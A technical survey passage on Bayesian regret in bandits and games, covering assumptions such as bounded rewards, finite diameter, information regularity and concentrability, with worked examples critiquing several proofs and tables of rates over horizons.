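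In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem because it focused on unknown games. They prove that Bayesian players with beliefs over this set of strategies converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in known repeated games. They find it surprising that the players can reach equilibria in mixed strategies, since nothing requires a Bayesian player to randomize.

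When the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough for optimal play. Leike and colleagues explain that a Bayes-optimal player may avoid an action because it believes the action could do permanent harm, and so never find out that it is safe. Discounting can have a similar effect in the two-arm example. With γ = 0.9 and a probability of 0.05 that the unknown arm is better, trying that arm has an expected value of 4.82, and staying with the known arm has 5. The Bayes-optimal learner therefore never tries the unknown arm, and its Bayesian regret in undiscounted reward grows by 0.02 a round. Posterior sampling keeps exploring, and both papers prove that players who use it converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any unknown computable game, provided their priors cover the set of strategies and games.

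None of these convergence theorems gives a rate for regret, but a grain of truth limits errors in prediction. If a player gives prior probability w to the true strategies in a known game, it assigns every possible history at least w times that history's true probability. The expected KL divergences between the true probabilities and the player's predictions therefore add up to at most log(1/w) over the whole game, or about 13.8 if w is one in a million. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected number of rounds in which the player's predictions for the next round are wrong by more than 0.1 is then at most about 690, however long the game lasts.

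But this limit applies only to predictions about what happens after the actions the player actually takes. Regret also depends on how the others would respond to actions the player never tries, and a player can predict accurately without learning this. Convergence to an equilibrium doesn't guarantee low regret against a chosen benchmark either. In the prisoner's dilemma example, Leike and colleagues note that Bayes-optimal players either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever. Players who end up defecting have linear regret relative to the cooperative equilibrium, even though both had a grain of truth.

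## Assumptions about rewards and the environment

Correct beliefs do not guarantee sublinear regret. The learner may need longer than the whole run to find out which action is better, or one early mistake may reduce its reward in every later round. Proofs rule out these cases with assumptions about the size of rewards, how the learner can move between states, and how quickly it gets information.

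### Bounded rewards

Most proofs assume that rewards stay within a known range, $|r| \le R_{\max}$. Yueh and colleagues use rewards between −1 and 1, and Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues use rewards between −1 and 0. Xie and colleagues enforce the assumption by capping each component of an agent's reward at $R_{\max}$.

Information-theoretic proofs use the range of the rewards when applying Pinsker's inequality. If rewards vary by up to w instead of 1, the bound on the information ratio for a K-armed bandit changes from K/2 to w²K/2, and the regret bound is multiplied by w.

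A rare, very large prize shows why some limit on rewards is necessary. Suppose the known arm pays 0.5 every round. The unknown arm is equally likely to pay nothing ever or to pay 1,000,000 with a probability of one in a million per round, which is an average of 1. Over 10,000 rounds, even a learner that always pulls the unknown arm has at most a 1% chance of seeing a prize. Until it sees one, it has almost no evidence about which case is true, and whichever arm it pulls, its expected reward is 0.5 below the better arm's in one of the two cases. Any learner's Bayesian regret is therefore at least 2,475, or almost 0.25 a round.

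If rewards are unbounded, no sublinear bound on Bayesian regret can hold for every prior. For any horizon T, an action might offer a prize of 100T with probability 1/(100T) in each round. Its mean reward would be 1, but the prize would have at most a 1% chance of appearing within T rounds, so the learner usually couldn't tell whether the action was worth choosing. A much longer run would reveal this, but a larger and rarer prize would cause the same problem at that longer horizon.

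Some proofs replace the fixed range with sub-Gaussian noise. If μ is an arm's mean reward, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda(r-\mu)}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2} \quad \text{for every } \lambda.$$

This condition allows normally distributed noise, which has no upper limit. Rewards within a range of width w satisfy it with σ = w/2. Fixing σ in advance rules out the rare prize, because the required σ grows almost in proportion to the prize. The condition limits only the noise around each mean, so a proof also needs a limit on how far apart the means can be. Otherwise, the expected regret of a single round could be infinite.

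Yueh and colleagues also use the reward range to handle short runs. Over K episodes of H steps, rewards between −1 and 1 limit regret to 2KH. One term in their proof, $12H^2SAB$, does not depend on K, where S is the number of states and A and B are the numbers of actions of the two players. The smaller of 2KH and this term is at most the square root of their product, so the term adds no more than $H\sqrt{24KHSAB}$, which grows with √K like the rest of the bound.

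With discounting, Liu and colleagues' proof requires an upper bound L on |r + V(s)|, the absolute value of a reward plus an estimated future value. Their linear example has normally distributed noise, so no finite L covers every outcome. They choose an L that holds with probability 1 − δ and state that the regret bound holds with the same probability. But Bayesian regret is an average over all outcomes, so a complete proof must also bound the loss in the remaining cases.

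### Reaching every state

In a game that never restarts, a bounded loss per round can still add up to linear regret. For example, suppose the learner starts in a hall with two levers and receives a reward of 0 for each round it spends there. One lever leaves it in the hall, and the other drops it into a cell, where it receives −1 each round. Each lever is equally likely to be the safe one. The opponent can keep the cell locked, so a learner that pulls the wrong lever can lose 1 in every round after that.

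A player who knew the game would always pull the safe lever and lose nothing. The learner's first pull puts it in the cell half the time, where it stays if the opponent never unlocks the door. The learner's Bayesian regret is then (T − 1)/2, or about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, and no algorithm can do better.

The finite-diameter assumption of Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues excludes this game:

$$\max_{s,s'}\;\max_{\pi^2}\;\min_{\pi^1}\; T^{\pi^1,\pi^2}_{s\to s'} \le D.$$

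Here $T^{\pi^1,\pi^2}_{s\to s'}$ is the expected number of rounds to get from s to s′ when the learner follows $\pi^1$ and the opponent follows $\pi^2$. Both policies are fixed but may randomize. The minimum is inside the maximum, so the learner's policy may depend on the opponent's.

Suppose the learner can force the cell door open with probability 1/10 per round, whatever the opponent does. Getting from the cell to the hall then takes 10 rounds on average, and getting from the hall to the cell takes one, so D is 10. The learner's first pick is still the wrong lever with probability 1/2, but it escapes after 10 rounds on average and then knows which lever is safe. Its total Bayesian regret over a long run is about 5.

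In the proof, the assumption ensures that the game has the same long-run value J(θ) from every state. It also ensures that some function v solves the Bellman equation

$$J(\theta) + v(s) = \mathrm{val}\left\{ r(s,\cdot,\cdot) + \sum_{s'} \theta(s' \mid s,\cdot,\cdot)\, v(s') \right\},$$

where val is the value of the one-round game in the braces. The difference between v at two states is the total advantage of starting in one instead of the other. The largest such difference is the span, and it limits how much a wrong transition probability can cost. In the example, the span is 10, the expected loss from starting in the cell.

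In *REGAL*, Bartlett and Tewari (2012) prove that the span is never larger than the diameter in MDPs with rewards between 0 and 1. The span can be much smaller. If being in the cell lowered the reward by only 0.1 per round, the span would be 1, although escaping would still take 10 rounds. They also prove that some dependence on distance is unavoidable, because for any algorithm there are MDPs in which regret is at least of order $d\sqrt{SAT}$, where $d$ is an upper bound on the expected time needed to reach the best state.

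Bartlett and Tewari assume that an MDP is weakly communicating, meaning that the learner can travel between any two states, except states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. They explain that no regret guarantee is possible for MDPs in general, because the learner may start in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards.

Replacing the diameter with the span is difficult if the learner does not know the span. Bartlett and Tewari prove their best bound for an algorithm that nobody can run, because one of its settings depends on how often the learner will visit each state in the coming episode. A second version does not need this information, but it takes an upper bound on the span as an input. A third version guesses the length of each episode instead, but *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) reports a mistake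 in the proof of that version's regret bound. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues also assume that the learner knows an upper bound on the span.

Ergodicity is a much stronger condition. It requires play to reach every state from every other state in finite expected time under every pair of fixed policies, not just under a well-chosen policy for the learner. The game with the breakable door isn't ergodic, because a learner that always pulls the safe lever never reaches the cell. In an ergodic game, the learner visits every state however it behaves, but it still has to try the different actions in each one.

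Whether a game is assumed to be ergodic or only to have finite diameter makes a large difference to some algorithms. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues report that an earlier optimistic algorithm by Wei, Hong and Lu has regret of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$ in ergodic games, where A is the number of joint actions, but of order $(DS^2AT^2)^{1/3}$ under finite diameter. When the run becomes 100 times longer, the first bound grows tenfold and the second about 22-fold. The faster growth comes from approximating the endless game by a series of finite ones. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues prove the √T rate for posterior sampling under finite diameter alone.

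Yueh and colleagues point out that episodic play needs neither assumption. If play restarts in the hall every 20 rounds, a learner that pulls the wrong lever loses at most 19 in reward, even if the cell is locked, and then knows which lever to pull.

| Version of the game | Finite diameter | Ergodic | Lowest possible Bayesian regret over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent can keep the cell locked | No | No | About 5,000 |
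| Learner can force the door | Yes, D = 10 | No | About 5 |
| Locked cell, but a restart every 20 rounds | Not needed | Not needed | 9.5 |

Liu and colleagues study play without restarts, but they also make no reachability assumption. They do not need one because their discounted definition counts an irreversible mistake only once. With γ = 0.9, the Bayesian regret in the locked game is 4.5, no matter how long the learner stays in the cell.

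### Information regularity

The agent of Liu and colleagues computes a policy from the data it has and follows that policy until the entropy of its posterior has fallen by more than log 2, or one bit. It then adds the new data and plans again. The proof allows for a loss each time the policy changes, so these changes must be rare.

Let D₁ be the data at an earlier time and D₂ the data at a later one, and let ξ(s,a) be the next state and reward after action a in state s. Information regularity is the condition that, for some constant η,

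$$H(\theta \mid D_1) - H(\theta \mid D_2) \le \log 2 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; I(\theta;\xi(s,a) \mid D_1) \le 4\eta\, I(\theta;\xi(s,a) \mid D_2).$$

If the learner's uncertainty about the environment has fallen by at most one bit since an earlier time, it could have learned at most 4η times as much from an action then as it can now.

The proof first shows that the squared error of a prediction is, on average, at most $2L^2$ times the information that the action would have provided when the agent last planned. Summing these amounts does not give a useful bound, because the agent may have received much of the same information since then. Regularity bounds each amount by $4\eta$ times the information available in the current round. By the chain rule, the information gained in successive rounds adds up to $G_T$, the expected fall in entropy over the whole run. The expected squared errors on the actions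 the agent takes therefore add up to at most $8\eta L^2 G_T$.

The condition fails in the earlier example, where the known arm gives a reward of 0.5 and the unknown arm's reward is either always 0.9 or always 0.1, with equal probability. Both arms have the same expected reward at first. If the agent breaks the tie by pulling the unknown arm, that pull removes all of the agent's uncertainty, which is log 2, and further pulls provide no information. No finite η satisfies the condition, because log 2 would have to be at most 4η times zero.

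The agent now knows which arm is better, but the entropy has not fallen by *more* than log 2, so it never replans. If the unknown arm gives a reward of 0.1, the agent keeps pulling it and loses 0.4 a round. The Bayesian regret over 10,000 rounds is about 2,000.

Replanning after every round would solve the problem in this example and make the regularity condition unnecessary. However, the general proof would no longer work, because it allows a loss of up to 4L/(1−γ) for each plan, and with T plans this part of the bound would be linear in T.

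Liu and colleagues show how to satisfy the condition in linear kernel models. In these models, the value of the next state is a weighted sum of d known features plus normal noise, and the weights have a normal prior. If x measures the learner's current uncertainty about a prediction, the information from observing the outcome is ½ log(1 + x). A one-bit fall in entropy can reduce x to no less than a quarter of its earlier value. From this, Liu and colleagues obtain

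$$\eta = \frac{d}{\log(1+d)},$$

which is about 1.4 for one feature and 4.2 for ten.

The derivation bounds x by d using the inverse of a matrix built from a single feature vector, but such a matrix has no inverse when d is more than 1. The step is also unnecessary, because $(1+x)^4 \ge 1+4x$ for every positive x. Taking logs shows that log(1 + 4x) is at most 4 log(1 + x), so η = 1 is enough for any number of features.

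Xie and colleagues use a condition of the same form for teams of language models. They replace the unknown environment with the parameters of each agent's belief network and calculate entropy from the vectors these networks produce. The numbers in such a vector are not probabilities, so the result need not be an entropy, and a decrease in it need not equal the information the agents have gained. The chain rule that makes the condition useful to Liu and colleagues therefore does not apply here.

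### Concentrability

Information limits the learner's errors about the actions it takes. Regret also depends on the actions that the optimal policy would take, which the learner may know much less about. Concentrability relates the learner's errors about those actions to its errors about the actions it takes.

Let $e_t(s,a)$ be the learner's prediction error for action a in state s, meaning the error in its estimate of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Let $\nu^{\star}(\cdot \mid s_t)$ be the distribution of states that the optimal policy would visit from $s_t$, with later visits discounted. The assumption of Liu and colleagues is that a finite κ satisfies

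$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu^{\star}(\cdot\mid s_t)}\left[e_t(s,\pi^{\star}(s))^2\right]}{e_t(s_t,\pi_t(s_t))^2}\right] \le \kappa^2 T.$$

The numerator is the squared error along the optimal policy's path, and the denominator is the squared error for the action the learner takes. On average, the numerator may be at most κ² times the denominator.

The proof splits regret into two parts. One is the amount by which the learner overestimates its own policy, which depends on errors at the states and actions it visits. The other is the amount by which it underestimates the optimal policy, which depends on errors along that policy's path. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the second kind of error is at most the square root of the sum of the ratios times the square root of the sum of the squared errors on visited actions. This gives

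$$\sqrt{\kappa^2 T}\cdot\sqrt{8\eta L^2 G_T}.$$

The assumption fails if the learner predicts the rewards of its own choices perfectly but is wrong about a better choice. This happens in the earlier example, where the unknown arm is better with probability 0.095 and a learner that plans with averages never tries it. The learner's prediction for the known arm is exact, so the denominator is zero. If the unknown arm is better, the error in the numerator stays at 0.9 − 0.176 = 0.724 forever, so no finite κ is large enough.

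The formula is also a problem in less extreme cases, because it divides the errors before averaging over the posterior. Under a normal posterior, the error on the visited action can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the average of one over its square is infinite. In the linear models of Liu and colleagues, κ is therefore infinite unless the errors along the optimal path vanish at the same time. Averaging the numerator and denominator separately over the posterior before dividing would avoid this, and the Cauchy–Schwarz step would still work.

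### The regret bound of Liu and colleagues

The main theorem of Liu and colleagues combines information regularity and concentrability with exact posterior alignment. It bounds the Bayesian regret of their basic algorithm by

$$\mathfrak{R}(T) = O\left(\frac{(\kappa+1)\,L\sqrt{G_T}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{T} \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,T \;+\; \frac{L\,G_T}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The first term comes from prediction errors, where κ accounts for errors along the optimal path and 1 for errors along the visited path. The second term comes from the planner's error ε, since the planner may stop before it finds the best policy for its predictions. A constant ε makes this term linear in T, so Liu and colleagues suggest an ε of order 1/√T. The third term comes from changing plans, which happens at most $G_T/\log 2$ times on average after the first plan.

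The bound is of order √T only if $G_T$ stays bounded. It does when there are n possible environments, since their entropy is at most log n. In the linear models, $G_T$ grows as d log T, which adds a logarithmic factor.

The theorem statement omits a factor of √η from the first term, although earlier lines of the proof contain it. The omission does not affect the rate in T. For linear models, Liu and colleagues give a rate of $\sqrt{d^3T}$, up to κ, discount and logarithmic factors. This rate includes the √η factor. With η = 1, the same calculation would give d√T.

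The constants in the proof are large. With 1,024 equally likely environments, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, a perfect planner, and κ = η = 1, the bound is about 1,638√T + 4,840. Regret under the discounted definition cannot exceed 10 per round, so the bound is uninformative for about the first 28,000 rounds.

### Removing concentrability through exploration

Two other versions of the algorithm do not need the concentrability assumption. The first adds a bonus to the predicted reward of each action:

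$$\sqrt{2}\,L\,\sqrt{I(\theta;\xi(s,a)\mid D)},$$

where D is the data at the last plan. The expected error of a prediction is at most this large, so the bonus makes up for any underestimate along the optimal path, and the term with κ disappears. In exchange, the agent overestimates the actions it takes. The information budget also limits the sum of these bonuses, so they only add another term of order √T. The resulting bound has the same form as the theorem's, but without the factor κ + 1.

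The second version plans with a random draw from the posterior instead of an average. As in the proof for PSRL, the posterior-sampling identity removes the unknown optimal policy, so only errors on visited actions remain. Since the sampled and true environments are independent draws from the posterior, the expected squared difference between their predictions is twice the posterior variance. The factor of two changes the constant but not the rate.

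Both versions still rely on information regularity, as the example with a probability of 0.095 shows. When γ is 0.9, the bonus for the unknown arm is about 7.8, far more than the 0.324 by which its average prediction falls short of the known arm's reward. The agent therefore tries the unknown arm at once. But the agent's initial entropy is only 0.314, so it can never fall by log 2, and the agent never changes its plan.

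| Version | Reward lost over 10,000 rounds if the agent plans every round | Reward lost if it waits for entropy to fall by more than log 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictions | 380 | 380 |
| Average predictions plus a bonus | 0.36 | 3,620 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.72 | 688 |

With the published rule for changing plans, the bonus makes the result almost ten times worse. The agent pulls the unknown arm forever, which is the worse arm with probability 0.905. Posterior sampling draws one environment at the start and acts on it for the whole run. The example violates information regularity, so these losses do not contradict the theorems.

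### Concentrability for teams of language models

Xie and colleagues also list an assumption called concentrability, but it limits the errors themselves instead of their ratio. For N agents, they assume a finite κ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big((B_t - B^{\star})V_t\big)^2\right] \le \kappa^2 T.$$

The Bellman operator $B^{\star}$ turns an estimate of future value into the true expected reward plus discounted future value, and $B_t$ does the same using the learner's predictions. Each squared term is therefore the square of a prediction error at the agents' optimal actions.

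Bounded rewards already imply this condition. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and the estimates respect the same limits, then all discounted values lie between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. No error can exceed the width of that range, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big((B_t - B^{\star})V_t\big)^2 \le \frac{4NR_{\max}^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,T,$$

and $\kappa = 2R_{\max}\sqrt{N}/(1-\gamma)$ is always large enough. For three agents with $R_{\max} = 1$ and γ = 0.9, that is about 35. Every algorithm satisfies the condition with this κ, including one that never learns.

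A smaller constant κ does not rule out linear regret, because the condition still allows the same error in every round. The learner that always pulls the known arm has an error of 0.724 about the unknown arm in the 9.5% of cases where that arm is better. Its expected squared errors add up to about 0.05T, so it satisfies the condition with κ = 0.23 but still has linear regret.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality leads to the same conclusion in general. From this assumption, it gives only

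$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|(B_t - B^{\star})V_t\big|\right] \le \sqrt{NT\cdot\kappa^2T} = \kappa\sqrt{N}\,T,$$

which is linear in T. In the proof of Liu and colleagues, κ²T limits a sum of ratios, and a separate information budget keeps the total squared error on visited actions small. The version of Xie and colleagues has no such second factor. If the right-hand side of their assumption were κ² instead of κ²T, the sum of the errors would be at most $\kappa\sqrt{NT}$, but this would require the average squared error to shrink in proportion to 1/T.

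Xie and colleagues use the condition to neglect the difference between the states that two policies reach, but a limit on prediction errors does not justify this. In the lever game, a learner with perfect predictions still ends up in the hall under one policy and in the cell under another.

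## How regret grows with the horizon

When the assumptions about beliefs and environments hold, most of the proofs give a regret bound of order √T. Working out how long a learner needs requires knowing what T counts.

### Four horizons

T is the number of rounds. In episodic play, the learner plays K episodes of H steps each, so T = KH. In discounted play, the effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If a game ended with probability 1−γ after each round, it would last 1/(1−γ) rounds on average, and its expected total reward would equal the discounted reward of the endless game. The weight on each round falls gradually, so rounds beyond the effective horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 rounds carry about 63% of the total weight.

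T and K grow as the learner keeps playing, and "sublinear" means that regret grows more slowly than they do. H and 1/(1−γ) are fixed features of the problem, so they are part of a bound's constant.

### From a rate to a number of rounds

If the learner loses 1/√t in round t, its total loss over T rounds is at most 2√T. Losses of order 1/t add up to order log T, and losses of order $t^{-1/3}$ add up to order $T^{2/3}$. A regret bound of C√T limits the average loss per round to C/√T, which is at most ε after (C/ε)² rounds. With a bound of $CT^p$, reaching ε takes $(C/\varepsilon)^{1/(1-p)}$ rounds. The table shows the results for C = 1.

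| Bound on total regret | Loss in round t | Rounds until the average is at most 0.1 | Rounds until it is at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log T | Order 1/t | 36 | About 650 |
| √T | Order $t^{-1/2}$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| $T^{2/3}$ | Order $t^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $T^{0.9}$ | Order $t^{-1/10}$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{20}$ |

If regret is at most C√T after T rounds, the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given average regret per round grows with the square of C. Posterior sampling with ten arms has a bound of √(20T), so its average regret is at most 0.1 after 2,000 rounds and at most 0.01 after 200,000.

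These bounds apply to the average regret over all rounds, and the last action may be worse than that average. To choose a single action to keep, a learner can pick one of the T rounds at random and reuse its action from that round. Its expected loss per round then equals the average regret.

### When √T is the best possible rate

Devraj and colleagues studied the information ratio using problems that are also the standard ones for proving lower bounds. In these problems, one of K arms, chosen at random, gives a prize with probability 1/2 + g, and each of the others gives one with probability 1/2.

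Detecting a gap of g between two arms' mean rewards takes about 1/g² pulls of each arm, so finding the best of K arms takes about K/g² rounds. The learner loses g in most of those rounds, or about K/g in total. If the run of T rounds is too short to find the best arm, the learner loses about gT instead. The two losses are equal when g = √(K/T), where both are √(KT). For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the gap with the largest loss is about 0.03, and the loss is of order 316.

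*Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, the source of the 14√(KT) bound, also shows that for some prior, every algorithm has Bayesian regret of at least order √(KT).

Worst-case lower bounds lead to the same conclusion through the minimax theorem, which equates the lowest worst-case regret with the minimum Bayesian regret under the least favorable prior. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, prove this equality assuming only that the number of actions is finite. Their environments are sequences of outcomes fixed in advance, and they measure regret against the best single action in hindsight. The proof treats a policy as a random mixture of deterministic policies. These mixtures form a compact set, so a general theorem allows the learner and the environment to swap the order in which they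 choose.

If no algorithm can guarantee worst-case regret below some level, then some priors force Bayesian regret arbitrarily close to that level. Lattimore and Szepesvári also show that the √(2KT) bound for posterior sampling holds under every prior over sequences, so some algorithm's worst-case regret meets the same bound, which is half the best earlier one. The proof does not identify that algorithm, and *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) warns that having a good algorithm for each prior does not provide one for the worst case.

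### Logarithmic growth under a fixed prior

Regret can grow much more slowly in a single environment, where the gap is fixed, than in the lower-bound example, where the gap shrinks as the run gets longer. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) gives a short proof of this for upper-confidence-bound algorithms. Such an algorithm pulls an inferior arm with gap Δ only until the arm's confidence interval is narrower than the gap, which takes order log T/Δ² pulls. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm adds order log T/Δ in total. The logarithm appears because the intervals must hold in all T rounds, as in the confidence-width bound.

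Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that any algorithm that does well in every environment has regret that grows at least logarithmically with the horizon. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, explain that an algorithm that matches the Lai-Robbins lower bound must pull each inferior arm at least about (log T)/D times when the horizon T is long, where D is the KL divergence between that arm's reward distribution and the best arm's.

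Bayesian regret averages these amounts over the prior. Very small gaps make log T/Δ very large, but a gap of Δ can never cost more than ΔT. Ignoring constants, the regret for two arms is therefore about the smaller of the two. If the prior makes every gap between 0 and 1 equally likely, the average is

$$\int_0^1 \min\left\{\Delta T,\ \frac{\log T}{\Delta}\right\} d\Delta = \frac{\log T}{2}\left(1 + \log\frac{T}{\log T}\right),$$

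which grows as (log T)².

| Rounds | Hardest gap | Regret at that gap | Average over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 303 | 37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0037 | 3,717 | 84 |

Making the run 100 times longer increases regret at the hardest gap about 12-fold, but only slightly more than doubles the average regret over the prior. Gaps near the hardest one produce regret of about √T, but this prior gives them a probability of only about 1/√T, so they add little to the average. The √T lower bound is consistent with the logarithmic bounds because the prior may change with T in the lower bound but stays fixed as T grows in the logarithmic ones.

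Lai proved in 1987 that Bayesian regret grows as (log T)² in the long run, with matching upper and lower bounds. Later Bayesian work nevertheless concentrated on √T bounds. Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds*, derived the first logarithmic upper bounds that hold for runs of any length. Their algorithm, BayesUCB, plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound under the posterior. Suppose the reward noise has standard deviation σ and each arm's mean has a normal prior with standard deviation σ₀. While the confidence intervals hold, the number of pulls of an arm with gap Δ is at most about

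$$\frac{8\sigma^2\log T}{\Delta^2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}.$$

The prior saves the learner σ²/σ₀² pulls. With σ = 1, a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the first term is about 295. A prior with σ₀ = 0.1 reduces this to about 195.

Atsidakou and colleagues then average over the gaps and state one resulting bound as $c_\Delta\log T$, where $c_\Delta$ depends on the average of 1/Δ, with gaps below 1/T counted as 1/T. Under a normal prior this average grows as log T, so the bound is again of order (log T)². The bound is of order log T only if the prior makes small gaps rare enough, for example by ruling out gaps below some fixed size.

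For two arms with prior means μ₁ and μ₂, the constant in front of (log T)² is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_0}\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4\sigma_0^2}\right).$$

If the means are 1 apart, this is largest when σ₀ is about 0.71. A narrower prior makes it clearer in advance which arm is better, and a wider one makes large gaps more likely, which the learner detects quickly.

A similar algorithm that ignores the prior has the same leading term, because the reduction in regret from using the prior becomes negligible as T grows. The growth rate therefore doesn't show how much a prior helps in a run of moderate length. In simulations with ten arms and 1,000 rounds, BayesUCB had lower regret than the algorithm without a prior. BayesUCB's regret and the logarithmic bound both fell as one arm's prior mean moved away from the others, while an earlier √T bound stayed the same. But the logarithmic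 bound can be larger than the √T bound when gaps are small, so Atsidakou and colleagues recommend taking the minimum of the two.

The effect of the prior may not grow with T, even when the bound has a √T term. For linear bandits with normal priors and noise, *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) splits the regret of posterior sampling into a one-time regret from exploration and a term of order σd√T, where d is the number of features. Apart from logarithmic factors, making the prior ten times wider multiplies the first term by ten and leaves the second unchanged.

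The logarithmic results also assume a fixed, finite number of arms. In the earlier example with infinitely many arms, a learner that stops searching at the first arm within δ of the maximum needs about 1/δ tries, each of which adds about 1/2 to the regret. It then loses δ/2 a round on average. The total is about 1/(2δ) + δT/2, which is smallest at δ = 1/√T, where it equals √T. Regret grows as √T even though the prior is fixed, because there are always better arms left to find.

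All these rates describe averages over many runs. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) notes that even algorithms that match the Lai–Robbins bound can have very large regret with non-negligible probability.

### When information is costly or missing

In a bandit, the learner gets information by pulling arms that might be best, so each exploratory pull adds less regret as the learner rules out bad arms. Regret grows faster in problems where each exploratory step keeps adding the same amount of regret.

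Suppose a buyer chooses between two suppliers in each of T rounds but never finds out how good the purchased goods are. The buyer can send a delivery to a laboratory for a test, which costs 1 and reveals the quality but destroys the goods. After m tests, the buyer's estimate of the difference in quality has an error of order 1/√m, so the buyer may lose about T/√m by choosing the wrong supplier. The total loss, m + T/√m, is smallest when m = (T/2)^(2/3), and this minimum grows as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the buyer would run about 6,300 tests and lose about 18,900 in total, compared with 1,000 if the loss were √T.

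Posterior sampling fails here because it only takes actions that are optimal in some possible environment. Testing a delivery destroys it, which is never optimal, so posterior sampling never runs a test. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that its regret can grow linearly with the horizon in problems of this kind, known as partial monitoring, where the learner sees a signal instead of its reward.

With finitely many actions and outcomes, worst-case regret can grow with the horizon $T$ at only four rates. It is zero if one action is always best. It grows as $\sqrt{T}$ if the learner can compare any two neighboring candidates for the best action by playing only those two or equivalent actions. It grows as $T^{2/3}$ if some comparisons require other actions, and linearly if some pair cannot be compared using any combination of actions. By the minimax theorem, the same rates apply to Bayesian regret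 under the least favorable prior for each $T$.

*Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore, 2022) uses matching pennies in the dark, where the guesser never finds out whether it won, as an example of regret that grows linearly with the horizon. If the opponent shows the same side in every round, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails, any guesser loses half of the rounds on average, however long the game lasts.

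The information ratio can be adapted to these slower rates. Suppose the expected regret in a round, raised to the power λ, is at most Γ times the information gained. If the total information is at most G, Hölder's inequality gives

$$\text{Bayesian regret} \le (\Gamma G)^{1/\lambda}\,T^{1-1/\lambda}.$$

The usual ratio divides the squared loss by the information gained (λ = 2) and leads to a regret bound of order √T. Cubing the loss instead (λ = 3) leads to a bound of order $T^{2/3}$. If the buyer is uncertain about the difference in quality by an amount δ, it can run a test with probability δ. It then loses about 2δ in the round and gains information of order δ³. As δ shrinks, the ratio with λ = 2 grows without limit, but the ratio with λ = 3 stays near 8.

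Lattimore proves that, for every game with finitely many actions, the smallest usable λ under a related measure of information determines the exponent of T in the regret. Among games with infinitely many possible outcomes, every exponent from 1/2 to 1 occurs.

### When there is too much to search

Regret can also grow quickly when the learner sees the reward of every action it takes but has many actions to try. In a Lipschitz bandit, nearby actions have similar expected rewards. If the actions fill a d-dimensional cube, a grid with spacing w has about $w^{-d}$ points. Learning the best grid point adds about $\sqrt{w^{-d}T}$ to the regret, and the distance from that point to the true optimum adds about $wT$. The best spacing gives a regret of order $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, which matches the lower bound that Shufaro and colleagues derive for the worst prior. If the constant is 1, reaching an average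 regret of 0.1 per round in ten dimensions takes about $10^{12}$ rounds.

Logistic bandits can be harder still. An action a succeeds with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta a^{\top}\theta}}{1+e^{\beta a^{\top}\theta}},$$

where θ is an unknown vector and β controls how steep the curve is. When β is large, almost every action either nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Dong, Ma and Van Roy (2019), in *On the Performance of Thompson Sampling on Logistic Bandits*, construct problems in which each possible θ has one good action and all the others fail. A failure rules out little more than the action the learner just tried. With N equally likely possibilities, regret grows linearly for about the first N/2 rounds, whatever the algorithm. For a million possibilities, this phase lasts about 500,000 rounds.

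Since N can grow exponentially with the dimension d, Dong and colleagues prove that no bound polynomial in d times $T^{1-\epsilon}$ can hold for all logistic bandits, for any positive ε. Which problem is hard depends on the run length, as in the √T lower bound. In each of these problems, regret can grow slowly once the learner has found the good action.

The rate improves if the set of actions is the same as the set of possible θ, and all the vectors have length 1. The best action for one θ then also works for similar ones. Dong and colleagues prove a bound for posterior sampling of

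$$40d\sqrt{T\log\left(3+\frac{3\sqrt{2T}}{2d}\right)},$$

which does not depend on β. Even with two dimensions, this bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 only after about five million rounds. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) gives an alternative bound that grows only logarithmically with β.

### The effect of planning error

A learner that plans badly can also lose reward after it has learned everything it needs. In the theorem of Liu and colleagues, the planner's value for an action may differ by up to ε from the reward plus discounted future value that its own predictions imply. This error adds a term εT/(1−γ) to the bound. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the term is about 1 per round, and more data does not reduce it.

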